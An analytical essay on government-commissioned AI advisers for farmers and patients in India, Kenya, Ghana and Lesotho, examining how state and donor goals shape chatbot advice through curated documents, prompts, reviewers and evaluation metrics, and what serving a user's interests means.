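# Whose interests should state-commissioned advisory AI for farmers and patients serve?

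## How governments came to offer AI advice to farmers and patients

State-commissioned advisory AI is software that answers the public's questions about farming or health in ordinary language on a government's behalf. The commissioning state is the ministry, department or local government that orders, funds, formally endorses or puts its name on the system. The user is the person who asks the question. This may be a farmer, a patient, or a frontline worker, such as an extension officer or community health worker, who passes the answer on. India's agriculture ministry has run a chatbot for farmers since 2023 and launched a much broader one in February 2026. Kenya and South Africa have message services for pregnant women, and Lesotho's government is building its own AI adviser for farmers.

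The commissioning state, the user and the user's neighbours may want different answers to the same question. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer who, after a bad year, sends a chat app a photograph of her maize leaves and asks in Kikuyu what is wrong. The app identifies fall armyworm, a moth larva that devastates crops across Africa, and recommends a chemical spray she cannot afford. A ministry of agriculture still has reason to want her to spray, because it is responsible for the district's harvest and moths from her field will lay eggs in other people's. She might do better with a cheaper treatment that saves enough maize to eat, or with the news that this crop is no longer worth spending money on. Her neighbours might tell her to drop ash or soil into the funnel of the young leaves, as some African smallholders do.

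Suppose a pregnant woman messages a health service. The clinic is two hours away and she can't afford the fare, so she asks whether she can give birth at home with the attendant who delivered her sister's children. A health ministry that wants fewer mothers to die, and measures its progress by counting births in clinics, will want the adviser to tell her to go to the clinic. She wants to give birth safely without ruining her household, so she also needs to know which warning signs rule out staying at home and whether anyone will help with the fare. Her neighbours know that the road floods in April and that the clinic often has no nurse at night. All of these considerations are reasonable, but choices that other people made months earlier largely determine which of them reach her.

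### Too few officers

Agricultural extension services bring research and advice to farmers, traditionally through visiting officers. The United States set up its national system in 1914, and more than a hundred countries now run one. The nearest equivalent in health is the community health worker, usually a local resident with brief training who visits households, checks on pregnant women and small children, treats simple illnesses and sends serious cases to a clinic.

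India and Kenya have far too few extension officers. India has about 200,000 public extension officers, which Pethe puts at roughly one for every 1,150 farmers. Kenya has between 3,000 and 5,000, or about one for every 5,000 farmers. These ratios are rough, and the Indian one implies some 230 million farmers. That is twice the 110 million landowning farmers in NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), a page from the Indian government's policy think tank, so the ratio presumably includes tenants and labourers too. Pethe also gives benchmarks, which he credits to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, of one officer per 750 farmers for India and one per 400 for Kenya. It is not obvious why the benchmarks should differ, but no plausible correction to these figures would close Kenya's gap.

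Government agents reach about 10% of Indian farm households. They are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare, and women and farmers in dry or remote areas also miss out. In 2019 about 42% of Indian agricultural households got technical advice from at least one source during the main season, often from other farmers or from seed and pesticide shops, whose income depends on what they recommend. A state chatbot should therefore be judged against the alternatives most farmers have, which are a pesticide dealer, a neighbour or nobody, and only rarely a well-trained government agent with time to talk.

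Health ministries also face a shortage of workers. The World Health Organization projects a worldwide shortfall of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

### From broadcasts to chatbots

Long before AI, governments tried cheaper channels, first radio and then television, which carried farm programmes to millions of households at once. Pethe, who grew up in India in the 1980s and 1990s, remembers the weekly television show Krishi Darshan ("Agriculture View") as extremely dull, with advice too general for most farmers to act on. The non-profit Digital Green later made videos in which farmers taught other farmers, and cut the cost of getting one farmer to change one practice from about $35 to about $3.50.

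Text messages made it possible to send different advice to different places. Ahead of the 2025 monsoon, an AI-based pilot sent 38.8 million farmers in 13 Indian states local forecasts of when the rains would start. According to PIB, the government's press office, between 31% and 52% of the farmers surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation as a result. That is a large response to a text message, but the figures don't show whether harvests improved.

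Unlike broadcasts, call centres let farmers ask questions, and India opened a toll-free line, the Kisan Call Centre, in 2004. It now has 22 centres, and in 2026 the government renamed it the Kisan Helpline Centre and had it handle complaints as well as questions, according to IANS's *Dedicated Kisan Helpline Centre launched to support farmers of three NE states* (2026). A newer service, Kisan Sarathi, passes calls, texts and pictures to a suitable expert, who can look up the farmer's earlier questions. By June 2026 it was available in 768 districts, PIB reports. A person still has to answer each question, so both services are limited by the same shortage of advisers that made governments want them.

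Conversational AI removes that limit, since answering one more question costs very little. It also takes away some discretion. An extension officer who thinks the official recommendation is wrong for a particular field can quietly tell the farmer so without the ministry hearing of it. A chatbot works from the same instructions in every conversation, so they affect everyone who asks, for better or worse, and no officer is there to soften a bad one.

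In health, text messages have lasted longer. South Africa's National Department of Health launched MomConnect in 2014. Pregnant women register, usually at a clinic, then receive free messages timed to the stage of their pregnancy and can send questions to a help desk. In Kenya, the non-profit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers that carries the branding of county governments. Software sorts incoming questions by urgency, and human agents take over the worrying ones.

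### Kisan e-Mitra, Bharat-VISTAAR and the Lesotho plan

India's agriculture ministry launched the chatbot Kisan e-Mitra on 21 September 2023. It covers only PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays ₹6,000 a year to more than 90 million landholding farmers. A farmer can ask whether she qualifies, how to register or why an instalment has not arrived. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, farmers previously had to travel to a district office or service centre for an answer in most cases, which could cost them a day's earnings. In February 2024 the non-profit Wadhwani AI added a large language model to the service, with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and translation from Bhashini, the government's language platform. Wadhwani AI says it took on the project because farmers were waiting too long for answers and their questions were overwhelming block and district officials.

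The chatbot works in 11 languages. Its reported usage figures are inconsistent. Wadhwani AI reported about 13,000 queries a day in 2024. Apolitical, in a case study written with AI assistance, cites government reporting from April 2025 of over 20,000 a day and more than 9.2 million in total. *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026), the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's reply to parliament dated 10 February, gives over 8,000 a day and more than 9.5 million in total. If both totals are right, the chatbot answered only about 300,000 queries in ten months, or about a thousand a day, so either one of the counts is wrong or the ministry changed what it was counting. The number of people served is much smaller than the number of queries. Wadhwani AI's project page, *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*, reports answers to more than 290,000 farmers,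 about one in 300 of those the scheme pays.

Bharat-VISTAAR is far broader. According to the state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *Union Agriculture Minister Launches farmers’ digital companion ‘Bharat Vistaar’* (2026), the agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched it in Jaipur on 17 February 2026. Farmers can ask about crops, pests, soil, weather, market prices and government schemes through an app, a website or a phone line. People without smartphones can dial 155261 from any handset and talk to a voice assistant called Bharati. Tech Observer reports a budget of ₹150 crore (₹1.5 billion). The platform takes its material from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR), the Meteorological Department and state agriculture departments. At launch it worked in Hindi and English and covered ten central schemes, and by late July it covered 18.

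State governments are now adding their own languages and rules. Telangana's agriculture department signed an agreement to join the platform on 12 November 2026, the Telugu daily Andhrajyothy reported the next day. The plan was to launch a state portal and a Telugu app within 15 to 21 days and a WhatsApp chatbot within 45 to 60 days. Over the following six months to a year, the department plans to add state schemes and its own circulars, so that farmers in Telangana would get information from two governments through the same service. Maharashtra has a separate adviser, MahaVISTAAR, which people downloaded more than 3 million times within a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026).

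NITI Aayog's page lists "140M+ farmers connected" among Bharat-VISTAAR's impact metrics, which is more than the number of landowning farmers given on the same page. The figure looks like a target that was later presented as a result, because at the launch the minister described 140 million as the number the government "aims to empower", according to The Tribune's *farmers to get real time advice with vistaar*. The latest count is much lower. In a written reply to parliament in late July, a junior agriculture minister, Ramnath Thakur, said that the platform had served over 300,000 farmers and handled more than 7.2 million queries, as reported in IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). That is about 24 queries per farmer in about five months, so either a small group uses it heavily or the platform counts every turn of a conversation as a query.

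Thakur also told parliament that the government had made no comprehensive assessment of AI's impact on agriculture. In February, when asked whether the government had evaluated its digital farming programmes and their effect on yields and incomes, Thakur had answered "Yes Sir" and then given mostly counts of farmers, plots and queries. The official figures therefore give a rough idea of how much people use these advisers, but don't show whether farmers who followed the advice ended the season better off.

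Lesotho is at an earlier stage. Its chatbot is still in development, despite the headline of the government's 20 October 2026 press release, *Through New Artificial intelligence (AI)-Powered Chatbots Developed by Lesotho Government*. Nthati Moorosi, the minister for communications, science and technology, presented the chatbot as a way to improve farmers' access to information and advice, as part of a wider effort to make science contribute to economic growth, productivity and livelihoods.

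### How such an adviser works

Suppose the Kenyan farmer speaks her question into a typical system. Speech recognition software first turns the sound into written Kikuyu. A translation model then turns the Kikuyu into a language that the rest of the system handles well, often English. Next the system searches its knowledge base, the approved documents from which the adviser draws its answers. A common method is to convert every passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then converts the question in the same way and picks out the few passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's.

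The language model now receives the farmer's question, the passages and the system prompt. The system prompt contains the instructions that the model receives before every conversation from the operator, the body that builds a service on a model made by someone else. The operator might instruct the model to keep answers under a hundred words, to recommend no brands, or to send anyone who mentions poisoning to an emergency number. The model writes an answer from the passages, and the system translates it back and reads it aloud. Engineers call this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation. It makes invented answers less likely, though a model can still misread a passage or add something from its training. According to the World Bank, MahaVISTAAR follows much the same steps and shows the farmer where the information came from.

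Kisan e-Mitra is more rigid. It sorts each question into one of 49 categories, looks up the farmer's record and fills in a prewritten reply. This is probably the better design for a question about a late payment, since the answer is a fact in a database, but it would not work for a question about armyworm.

Errors accumulate across recognition, translation and search. If each step worked for 95 questions out of 100, and their failures were unrelated, only about 86 questions would reach the model intact and with the right passages attached. Local words are a weak point because the translation model may fail to translate a village's name for a pest. A careful design therefore has a call-centre agent, nurse or extension officer take over when the system cannot find an answer or the question looks dangerous. These staff are already in short supply, so somebody has to decide which questions they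 should handle.

### Who controls what

At least six parties have a hand in the answer.

| Party | Examples | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning state | India's agriculture ministry, a Kenyan county | The programme's goals, the approved documents, official records, the name on the service, whether it continues |
| Donor | Google.org, the World Bank | Money and specialist help, and often which results the builder has to report |
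| Non-profit builder | Wadhwani AI, Jacaranda Health | The system prompt, the search method, the testing, the rules for calling in a human |
| Model company | The firm that trained the language model | The model's training, its default behaviour, the terms on which others may use it |
| Frontline worker | An extension officer, a community health worker | Whether advice reaches the household, and what the worker adds to it or leaves out |
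| User | A farmer, a patient | What to ask, how much to disclose, whether to follow the answer |

These roles overlap in practice. The builder is usually the operator, but a ministry with its own engineers can fill that role, and a donor may provide technical help as well as money. In Maharashtra, a partnership between Korea and the World Bank brought in machine learning specialists to tune MahaVISTAAR's core algorithm. Officials and donors also act together as planners, who set a programme's goals for a whole population.

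A state that commissions an advisory system can also use it for its own work. Kerala's government is developing a platform called KATHIR with World Bank support. It will advise farmers on sowing, irrigation and crop disease, and officials will use it to map crops, estimate yields, count coconut trees and decide where support should go. Better maps should also improve the local advice farmers get. But officials can ask for changes during development, while most farmers will first see the platform when it is finished.

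## How a state's goals enter the advice

The officials who ask for changes to a platform like KATHIR usually have a target to meet. In October 2026 N. Chandrababu Naidu, chief minister of the south-eastern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, called for 2.5 million farmers there to take up natural farming, which replaces synthetic fertilisers and pesticides with preparations made on the farm, often from cow dung and urine. The programme has grown from 40,000 farmers in 2016 to 1.77 million, according to *Naidu Targets 25 Lakh Farmers For Natural Farming* (Ilyas, 2026). Naidu says it raises incomes by 47%, lowers costs and helps crops through drought. A chatbot that answers the same farmers' questions about pests can help or hinder the state in meeting that target.

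### What planners want

Andhra Pradesh's horticulture department has its own goals for FarmerChat, the AI chatbot that Digital Green launched in 2023. Its director, K. Sreenivasulu, wants higher yields, better quality and stronger links to markets. According to AgroSpectrum's *Digital Green in collaboration with Cisco CSR introduces new AI-Powered Advisory*, the project is meant to reach 50,000 farmers, get at least a quarter of them to adopt practices that the app recommends, and raise household income by a fifth over three years for 30% of active users. An adoption target counts a farmer as a success once she follows the advice, whether or not it helped her. The income target does measure a benefit to farmers, but its results take three years to arrive, while adoption shows up within a season.

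Other offices have different goals. A ministry that subsidises fertiliser pays for every extra bag, so its finance officials would like farmers to use less. Officials responsible for drinking water would agree, because nitrates and pesticides wash into wells. Regulators want farmers to buy only registered products. Departments that run benefit schemes want eligible people to enrol and fewer people to queue at their offices to complain. Reducing those queues was part of the reason for Kisan e-Mitra. Health ministries count antenatal visits, vaccinations and births in clinics. These goals can conflict within a single government. For example, an agriculture department that wants a bigger rice harvest may recommend more urea while the treasury is trying to stop paying for it. An adviser is likely to take on the goals of the office that ordered it.

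Donors' goals can also enter the advice. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funds FarmerChat, is working with Digital Green in Kenya and Brazil to add recommendations for regenerative farming practices, which are meant to rebuild the soil. Sharma explains in *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*, on the foundation's website, that the foundation also wants farmers to rely less on synthetic pesticides. A Kenyan farmer who asks about armyworm may therefore get an answer that reflects a New York foundation's view of pesticides, as well as her own ministry's.

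### Choosing the documents: Andhra Pradesh

The clearest documented case of a state's goal shaping an AI adviser's behaviour is FarmerChat in Andhra Pradesh. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from June and July 2025 with 17 developers and subject experts behind eight AI services. One of them, P14, an agricultural expert with 18 years' experience, described how FarmerChat adapts to local agriculture departments. The government of Andhra Pradesh, she explained, "doesn't want to promote chemical practices at all". For users there, the database contains only that government's documents, and the system never consults the general knowledge base it uses elsewhere.

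The restriction works through the search step. Suppose a farmer asks how to stop caterpillars eating her chillies. In a general knowledge base, the passages closest to her question might cover neem oil, pheromone traps, and an insecticide with its dose. If the software searches only documents from a department that promotes natural farming, it cannot find the insecticide passage and returns the next-closest one instead. The model still receives several relevant passages and writes a fluent answer. Nobody has to instruct it to avoid chemicals, so someone who read only the system prompt might find nothing unusual.

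Farmers' accounts fit this description. *Ask, and they receive*, a case study by the Indian management school ISDM, describes how Vemula Padmavathi, in Andhra Pradesh's Palnadu district, photographed the leaf borers in her rice. FarmerChat suggested sticky traps, pheromone traps and perches for birds that eat the insects. Hamilton's *An AI-Powered App Fights Climate Change While Revolutionizing Farming* reports that Sarita Damle, in Madhya Pradesh, asked about an infestation and got both a chemical and an organic treatment. She chose the organic one, and it worked. These are success stories about different pests and probably different versions of the app, so they are weak evidence.

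Digital Green's written rules for Bihar are better evidence. Experts there review the chatbot's answers and correct them for use as training data. According to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers mark both organic and chemical methods as valid where both are legitimate. They reject answers that recommend banned pesticides or leave out required safety instructions. So Digital Green leaves the choice between chemical and organic methods to the farmer in Bihar but, on P14's account, to the government in Andhra Pradesh.

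SaiPrasad Chirivirala, Digital Green's head of products, told ISDM that FarmerChat can now answer from outside its curated documents, for example when a farmer who has used one pesticide wants a recommendation for another. He made no exception for Andhra Pradesh, where the case study is set. According to Sharma, the reason for the change is that an early version that relied entirely on curated material failed to answer many of the farmers' questions. The evidence for the strict restriction is therefore one person's description from mid-2025, and Digital Green may have loosened it since.

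Chatbots in two other Indian states have had this kind of fallback from the start. The consultancy Samagra built Ama KrushAI for the government of Odisha and loaded its database with details of government schemes and officially certified growing practices. Software scores each entry from 0 to 1 for its similarity to a farmer's question. In an example from *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to deliver advisory to farmers* (Rajeev and Srinivas, 2023), a question about the red cotton bug scores 0.9 against the entry on managing that bug and 0.6 against one on fertilising cotton. Farmers get the state's recommendation if the database has a relevant one, and otherwise a general answer that the language model gives from its training. *Evolution of a farmer-facing chatbot* (Verma, 2025) describes how Samagra kept this design for later chatbots in Odisha and Uttar Pradesh.

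The fallback is risky because a model that answers from its training may recommend a banned product or the wrong dose. Many builders limit their advisers to approved documents for this reason. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five advisers in Kenya and Bihar, all of which draw on curated agricultural documents. Andhra Pradesh's test for leaving material out is unusual because it would exclude a passage giving the correct dose of a legal insecticide.

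The restriction probably met little resistance, because the state, Digital Green, the builder, and one of the main funders all wanted less chemical farming and so had little reason to keep the chemical passages. In The Hans India's *How AI Tools Empower Smallholder Farmers*, Digital Green says it builds regenerative practices into its advisory systems. It had also worked with RySS, the state's natural farming agency, on videos about growing green chillies.

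### Why the farmer cannot see what is missing

Every sentence in Padmavathi's answer may have been true, since pheromone traps catch borers and birds eat them. An omission is harder to detect than a false statement because it doesn't conflict with the label on the bottle, an officer's advice or last year's experience. To notice the omission, a farmer must already know that another treatment exists, or ask the same question from another state and see a longer list.

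Automated tests have the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues use software to compare a chatbot's answers with facts that experts have checked. If an answer recommends 5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water and the experts' figure is 0.5 ml, the software flags a serious contradiction. But the researchers instruct it to treat two different methods for the same purpose as compatible. That is sensible, since picking off caterpillars doesn't contradict spraying them. It also means an answer that recommends only neem oil passes this check even when the experts recommended only a spray.

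A second measure, recall, can detect omissions by calculating the share of the experts' facts that appear in the answer. If the experts list four treatments and the chatbot gives two of them, recall is 50%. This works only if the experts' list draws on more than the chatbot's library. If they compile it from the state's own documents, a chatbot that never mentions a synthetic pesticide can score 100%.

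Some omission is unavoidable. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, gave 26% of the facts that experts thought worth telling the farmer before Digital Green trained it on farming, and 50% afterwards. But the model presumably omits different facts for different questions, so a farmer who rephrases her question may get some of the missing ones. With a restricted library, the same information is missing every time, both for her and for any neighbours who use the same app.

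Accidental gaps are also easier to find. ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, whom families often ask about government benefits. When Rajasthan introduced LADO, a scheme that pays families who have a baby girl, ASHABot could not answer questions about it because nobody had added it to the knowledge base. Dennison and colleagues report that the team found the gap through health workers' feedback and the logs, and filled it. In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, a question about caterpillars gets a good answer about traps, so no failure will show up in the farmer's feedback or the logs.

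Farmers in Andhra Pradesh already know about pesticides. Kothapalli Jyothi, another farmer in the ISDM case study, used to take a damaged plant to a shop and ask for a remedy. The restriction deprives farmers of advice about chemicals from a source that isn't selling them, including advice that a spray isn't worth buying. It may also keep them from hearing about the drawbacks of natural farming. Rajkumar Leve, an extension agent in Madhya Pradesh who serves 1,000 farmers, told Hamilton that output falls for a couple of years after a switch to natural methods, and that many farmers' margins are too thin to bear it. Leve still thinks natural farming is the way forward, but a government trying to recruit another 700,000 farmers has less reason than he does to mention this drop in its leaflets. A later section considers whether public goals can justify such a restriction.

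### A refusal that the user can see

ASHABot also rejects any question from a health worker about the sex of a fetus, because Indian law prohibits revealing it. The ban is meant to prevent the abortion of female fetuses. The developers block these questions with a filter that runs before the system searches for an answer.

This refusal puts the state's goal above the user's wishes just as the restriction in Andhra Pradesh does, and it is more absolute. But the health worker knows that her question went unanswered, and she can find out why, because the rule comes from a published law that also binds doctors and clinics. Andhra Pradesh discourages pesticides, but farmers can still buy them, and a farmer who gets an answer about traps has no sign that a policy shaped it.

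Visible rules can still go wrong. A filter that blocks everything about a baby's sex could also block a question about LADO, which pays out only for girls. But the health worker would see the refusal and could report it, much as health workers' feedback exposed the missing scheme.

### Prompts, reviewers and the name on the service

The most direct way for an operator to give an advisory AI a goal is to write it in the system prompt. Builders can also use the prompt to benefit users. VetBot, a chatbot for livestock owners in India, avoids treatments that a low-income farmer could not afford, and its developers use prompts to put answers into simple local language. Operators can also suggest questions to users. FarmerChat offers three follow-up questions after each question a farmer asks, and its 2026 version adds starter questions based on her crop, location and season, according to Rural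 Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. These suggestions help farmers who don't know what to ask, but they also let the operator influence which topics farmers read about, such as compost or fertiliser prices.

Many services then run an automated check. In FarmerChat and PROMPTS, the Kenyan maternal health service, a second language model reads each draft and rejects those that break written guidelines. The developers of PROMPTS trained the software that sorts its messages by urgency on about 100,000 earlier messages that people had labelled. The AI now handles roughly 80% of incoming messages. The developers set the urgency cut-off that determines which mothers talk to a person, and a county that wants to save on staff could ask them to move it.

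Scoring rules can favour one kind of advice without anyone intending it. Singh and colleagues award an answer up to seven points for being specific. Their example of a top-scoring answer recommends 200 litres an acre of Jeevamrit, a fermented mixture used in natural farming. One of its seven points is for the claim that Jeevamrit makes nutrients available more effectively than chemical fertilisers alone. The point is for including a comparison, and whether the comparison is true is left to a separate test.

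Human reviewers have a more lasting effect when their corrections are used for training. In Bihar, Digital Green's team of four experts, including extension officers and agronomists from non-profits, corrected answers to 11,966 questions, which yielded about 110,000 separate facts for training. Their judgement therefore affects everyone who asks later. By contrast, doctors check each message from CataractBot, an Indian service for eye surgery patients, before the patient sees it, so their judgement affects one patient at a time. The Digital Green experts agreed on doses more than 90% of the time, but less often on organic versus chemical methods. Once a model has learned a preference like that in training, it cannot be removed by deleting a document or a line in a prompt.

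The name on the service affects how much weight users give its answers. PROMPTS starts work in a Kenyan county only after signing an agreement with the county government, whose name on the messages helps mothers trust them. When Digital Green advertised FarmerChat on Facebook under its own name, many farmers thought the free service was a scam. In Andhra Pradesh, FarmerChat has official backing, and The South India Times' *AP Government Launches Farmer Chat App to Support Farmers* describes it as the state government's own app. AgroSpectrum reports that Naidu attended the event where Digital Green exchanged an agreement to deploy it among women's groups. A government name makes people more likely to follow the advice, whether good or bad, but it also gives alert users a reason to suspect that government policy has shaped the advice.

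### Pezego-HITL: pest advice checked against Ghana's rules

In Andhra Pradesh, the state influences the advice by excluding passages. Pezego-HITL, a system for pest advice in Ghana, instead checks each answer against explicit rules, which makes the state's influence easier to inspect. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from the universities of Sheffield and Ghana and a Liverpool company, describes the system. HITL stands for "human in the loop", and the humans are extension officers employed by Ghana's agriculture ministry.

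A farmer sends a pest report through an app. The system first looks for an earlier case that an officer has already approved. The crop, the pest and the growth stage must all match exactly. If they do, the system calculates a similarity score:

$$s = 0.6 \times s_{\text{struct}} + 0.4 \times s_{\text{semantic}}$$

The first term measures how well the locations match, and the second measures how similar the descriptions of the damage are. The system can reuse the approved answer if the score is at least 0.83. Location weighs heavily in that score. If the locations match perfectly, the descriptions need to score only 0.575, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.83. If the location score is below about 0.72, the system can't reuse the answer even when the descriptions are identical.

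When no earlier case is close enough, the system writes a new answer in stages.

1. *Structured retrieval.* The system turns the report into a database query for pesticides registered for that crop and growth stage. An ordinary search for similar passages might return a chemical that is approved for tomatoes when the farmer grows maize.
2. *Drafting.* A language model writes the advice from the results, under instructions not to recommend any chemical that the retrieved documents don't list.
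3. *Constraint audit.* Another model checks the draft against the register of Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency, the dose limits for the growth stage and any regional bans. If the draft breaks a rule, this model returns an error code and instructions for a rewrite.
4. *Officer review.* An extension officer from the farmer's area approves the draft or edits it.
5. *Storage.* The approved answer joins the store of earlier cases. The developers also use officers' edits to improve the prompts and to find gaps in the database.

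Officer review restores some of the discretion that a chatbot takes away, because someone who knows the district can overrule the official recommendation. It is less clear whether officers review reused answers. Li and colleagues say in one place that the system serves them immediately, and in another that it gives them to officers as ready-made templates to check. If no officer checks them, one officer's edit could reach every farmer with a similar report. Some edits added the names of commercial pesticides, so one officer's preferred brand could become the standard advice for a district. Reused answers also skip the audit that new drafts get, so if Ghana bans a chemical, someone has to remove the old answers that recommend it.

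### Two ways of scoring the answers

Li and colleagues score the system with two rates. The Policy Alignment Rate is the share of answers that satisfy every rule:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}{N}, \qquad p_i = c_{i1} \times c_{i2} \times \dots \times c_{iM}$$

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of rules, and p_i is the policy score of answer i. Each term c is 1 if the answer satisfies that rule and 0 if it doesn't. These terms are multiplied together, so an answer that breaks any rule scores zero.

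The Agronomic Utility Rate measures how complete the advice is:

$$\text{AUR} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_N}{N}, \qquad u_i = \frac{a_{i1} + a_{i2} + \dots + a_{iK}}{K}$$

Here u_i is the utility score of answer i, and K is the number of items a useful answer should contain, such as the dose, the dilution and safety instructions. Each term a is 1 if the answer contains that item and 0 if it doesn't. The formula averages these terms, so an answer that contains only some of the items gets partial credit.

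Take four invented answers about armyworm in maize, with three rules and three useful items.

| Answer | Registered product | Legal dose | Safe wait before harvest | Policy score | States dose | States dilution | States safety steps | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
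| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Policy Alignment Rate is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. The Agronomic Utility Rate is (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1) / 4, or about 0.92. Each half of the table has eleven ones and one zero, but the zero lowers the policy rate three times as much. Scoring policy more strictly is reasonable when one broken rule can mean poison on food.

The researchers ran 1,240 simulated pest reports through Pezego-HITL and four simpler designs, all using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. The last column gives the time within which 95% of answers arrived.

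| Design | PAR | AUR | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.62 | 0.78 | 8.4 |
| With a search for similar passages | 0.71 | 0.84 | 12.1 |
| With database queries | 0.83 | 0.88 | 14.8 |
| With a second model that criticises drafts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 28.6 |
| Pezego-HITL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 12.9 |

Compliance improved most when the system switched from passage search to database queries. The system was fast because it could reuse stored cases, which matched 739 of the 1,240 reports. The full system scored 0.86 and 0.88 when a small open-source model replaced GPT-5.4 nano.

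A Policy Alignment Rate of 0.94 means that about 74 of the 1,240 answers broke at least one rule. The system also had an advantage, because it checks its drafts against much the same rules used to grade them. The grader was another language model. When Li and colleagues compared its judgments with officers' decisions on 135 reports from training workshops, it caught 16 of the 19 that officers had substantially changed and wrongly flagged two others. These counts give an accuracy of 96%, although the paper reports 92%. The three misses matter more, because overlooking some bad answers makes the system look slightly better than it is.

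The officers made substantive changes to 19 workshop reports and accepted the other 116 without any. The changes involved the choice of pesticide or its dose in 16 reports, and protective clothing or other safety advice in nine. In nine reports, the officers added ways of checking the field or controlling pests without chemicals. On average, they changed 38% of the words in the reports they altered.

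### Advice that scores full marks and loses money

Suppose answer A tells a farmer to spend 300 cedis on a registered insecticide to save maize worth 200. It still scores 1 on policy and 1 on utility. The product is legal, the dose is correct and the instructions are complete, and she is 100 cedis worse off. Neither formula has a term for the price of the treatment, the value of the crop or whether the farmer has the cash. (The next section explains why a higher yield can leave a farmer poorer.)

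The utility rate may even penalise the better advice. If the infestation is light, an honest adviser might tell the farmer to leave it alone and check again in a week. That answer passes on policy because it breaks no rule about chemicals, but it loses marks for omitting the dose and dilution unless the grader treats those items as irrelevant. The same applies to advice to drop ash into the funnel of the leaves. A developer who tuned the system to raise its utility rate could end up with one that recommends more spraying, even if nobody decided that farmers should spray more.

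Both rates also miss the kind of omission that P14 described in Andhra Pradesh, because they score what is in the answer against a fixed list. If a ministry removed half the legal products from the database because it disliked them, answers drawn from the other half could still score 1 on both.

Li and colleagues also surveyed people who had used the system. The 30 extension officers surveyed were nearly all of those in the pilot, and each supports about 1,480 farmers on average. They rated the ability to edit the AI's advice at 4.33 out of 5, and 14 agreed that they had seen the AI make mistakes. Their estimates of how much crop loss a farmer could avoid by using the app were evidently guesses, since four officers chose less than 5%, five chose more than 50%, and the rest were spread in between.

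The 36 farmers grew mostly maize in the Ashanti region. Two-thirds had previously bought sprays from a local shop without advice, so the system could easily improve on what they had done before. All but two agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. Most also thought the app had saved much of their crop, but the researchers did not measure harvests. They asked whether the app had helped farmers avoid losing money to crop damage, but not what the farmers had spent on the treatment.

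## What it means to serve the interests of a farmer or patient

We can't say what an adviser should have told the farmer who spent 300 cedis to save maize worth 200 until we decide what it means to serve her. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes several possibilities. An AI system could do what a person tells it to do, what she means by that, what her behaviour shows she prefers, what she would want if she were rational and informed, or what is objectively good for her. It could also do what it morally ought to do, which brings in other people's claims. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have since discussed those claims, and a later section covers them.

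### Five answers to the same question

Two invented examples show how much answers can differ on what it means to serve a user's interests. A farmer asks which fertiliser dose will give her the biggest maize harvest. A labourer paid by the day asks which antibiotic to take for a cold.

| What the adviser serves | Answer to the farmer | Answer to the labourer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal request | The full recommended dose | The name of an antibiotic |
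| Intention | The dose that leaves her with the most food and money, which is why she wants a big harvest | Whatever gets him back to work soonest |
| Present preferences | No fertiliser, because she has never bought any | An antibiotic, because he buys one for every cold |
| Informed preferences | A small dose, if she knew what each dose costs and earns | Paracetamol and rest, if he knew that antibiotics don't cure colds |
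| Wellbeing | A small dose, but only after she has set aside enough to eat until harvest | Two days off work, even if he would rather keep earning |

The literal request is the easiest to serve and to check, but it may not match what the person wants. Gabriel's example is King Midas, who was granted his request that everything he touched turn to gold. An adviser can often find out the intention behind a request with one question, such as how much the farmer can spend or whether she means to sell the maize. But an intention can rest on a mistake, as when the labourer asks for an antibiotic because he believes it will get him back to work on Monday.

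Following people's present preferences seems to respect their choices, but one choice can have many explanations. The farmer may skip fertiliser because she thinks it ruins the soil, because the nearest shop is 20 kilometres away, or because she has no cash at planting time. A system that learned from her past behaviour might stop mentioning fertiliser in all three cases. Gabriel adds that behaviour reveals little about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. How a woman deals with headaches doesn't show what she would want if she began to bleed heavily in pregnancy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that present preferences are not a sufficient guide, because they may be vague, misinformed, harmful or the product of hardship.

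A user's informed preferences are what she would choose if she knew more. Serving them corrects for ignorance but leaves the goals to her. A well-informed farmer still decides how much risk she can tolerate and whether a school fee matters more than a bag of urea. But nobody can observe these informed choices, so someone at the operator or the ministry has to guess them, and may guess that she would agree with the ministry.

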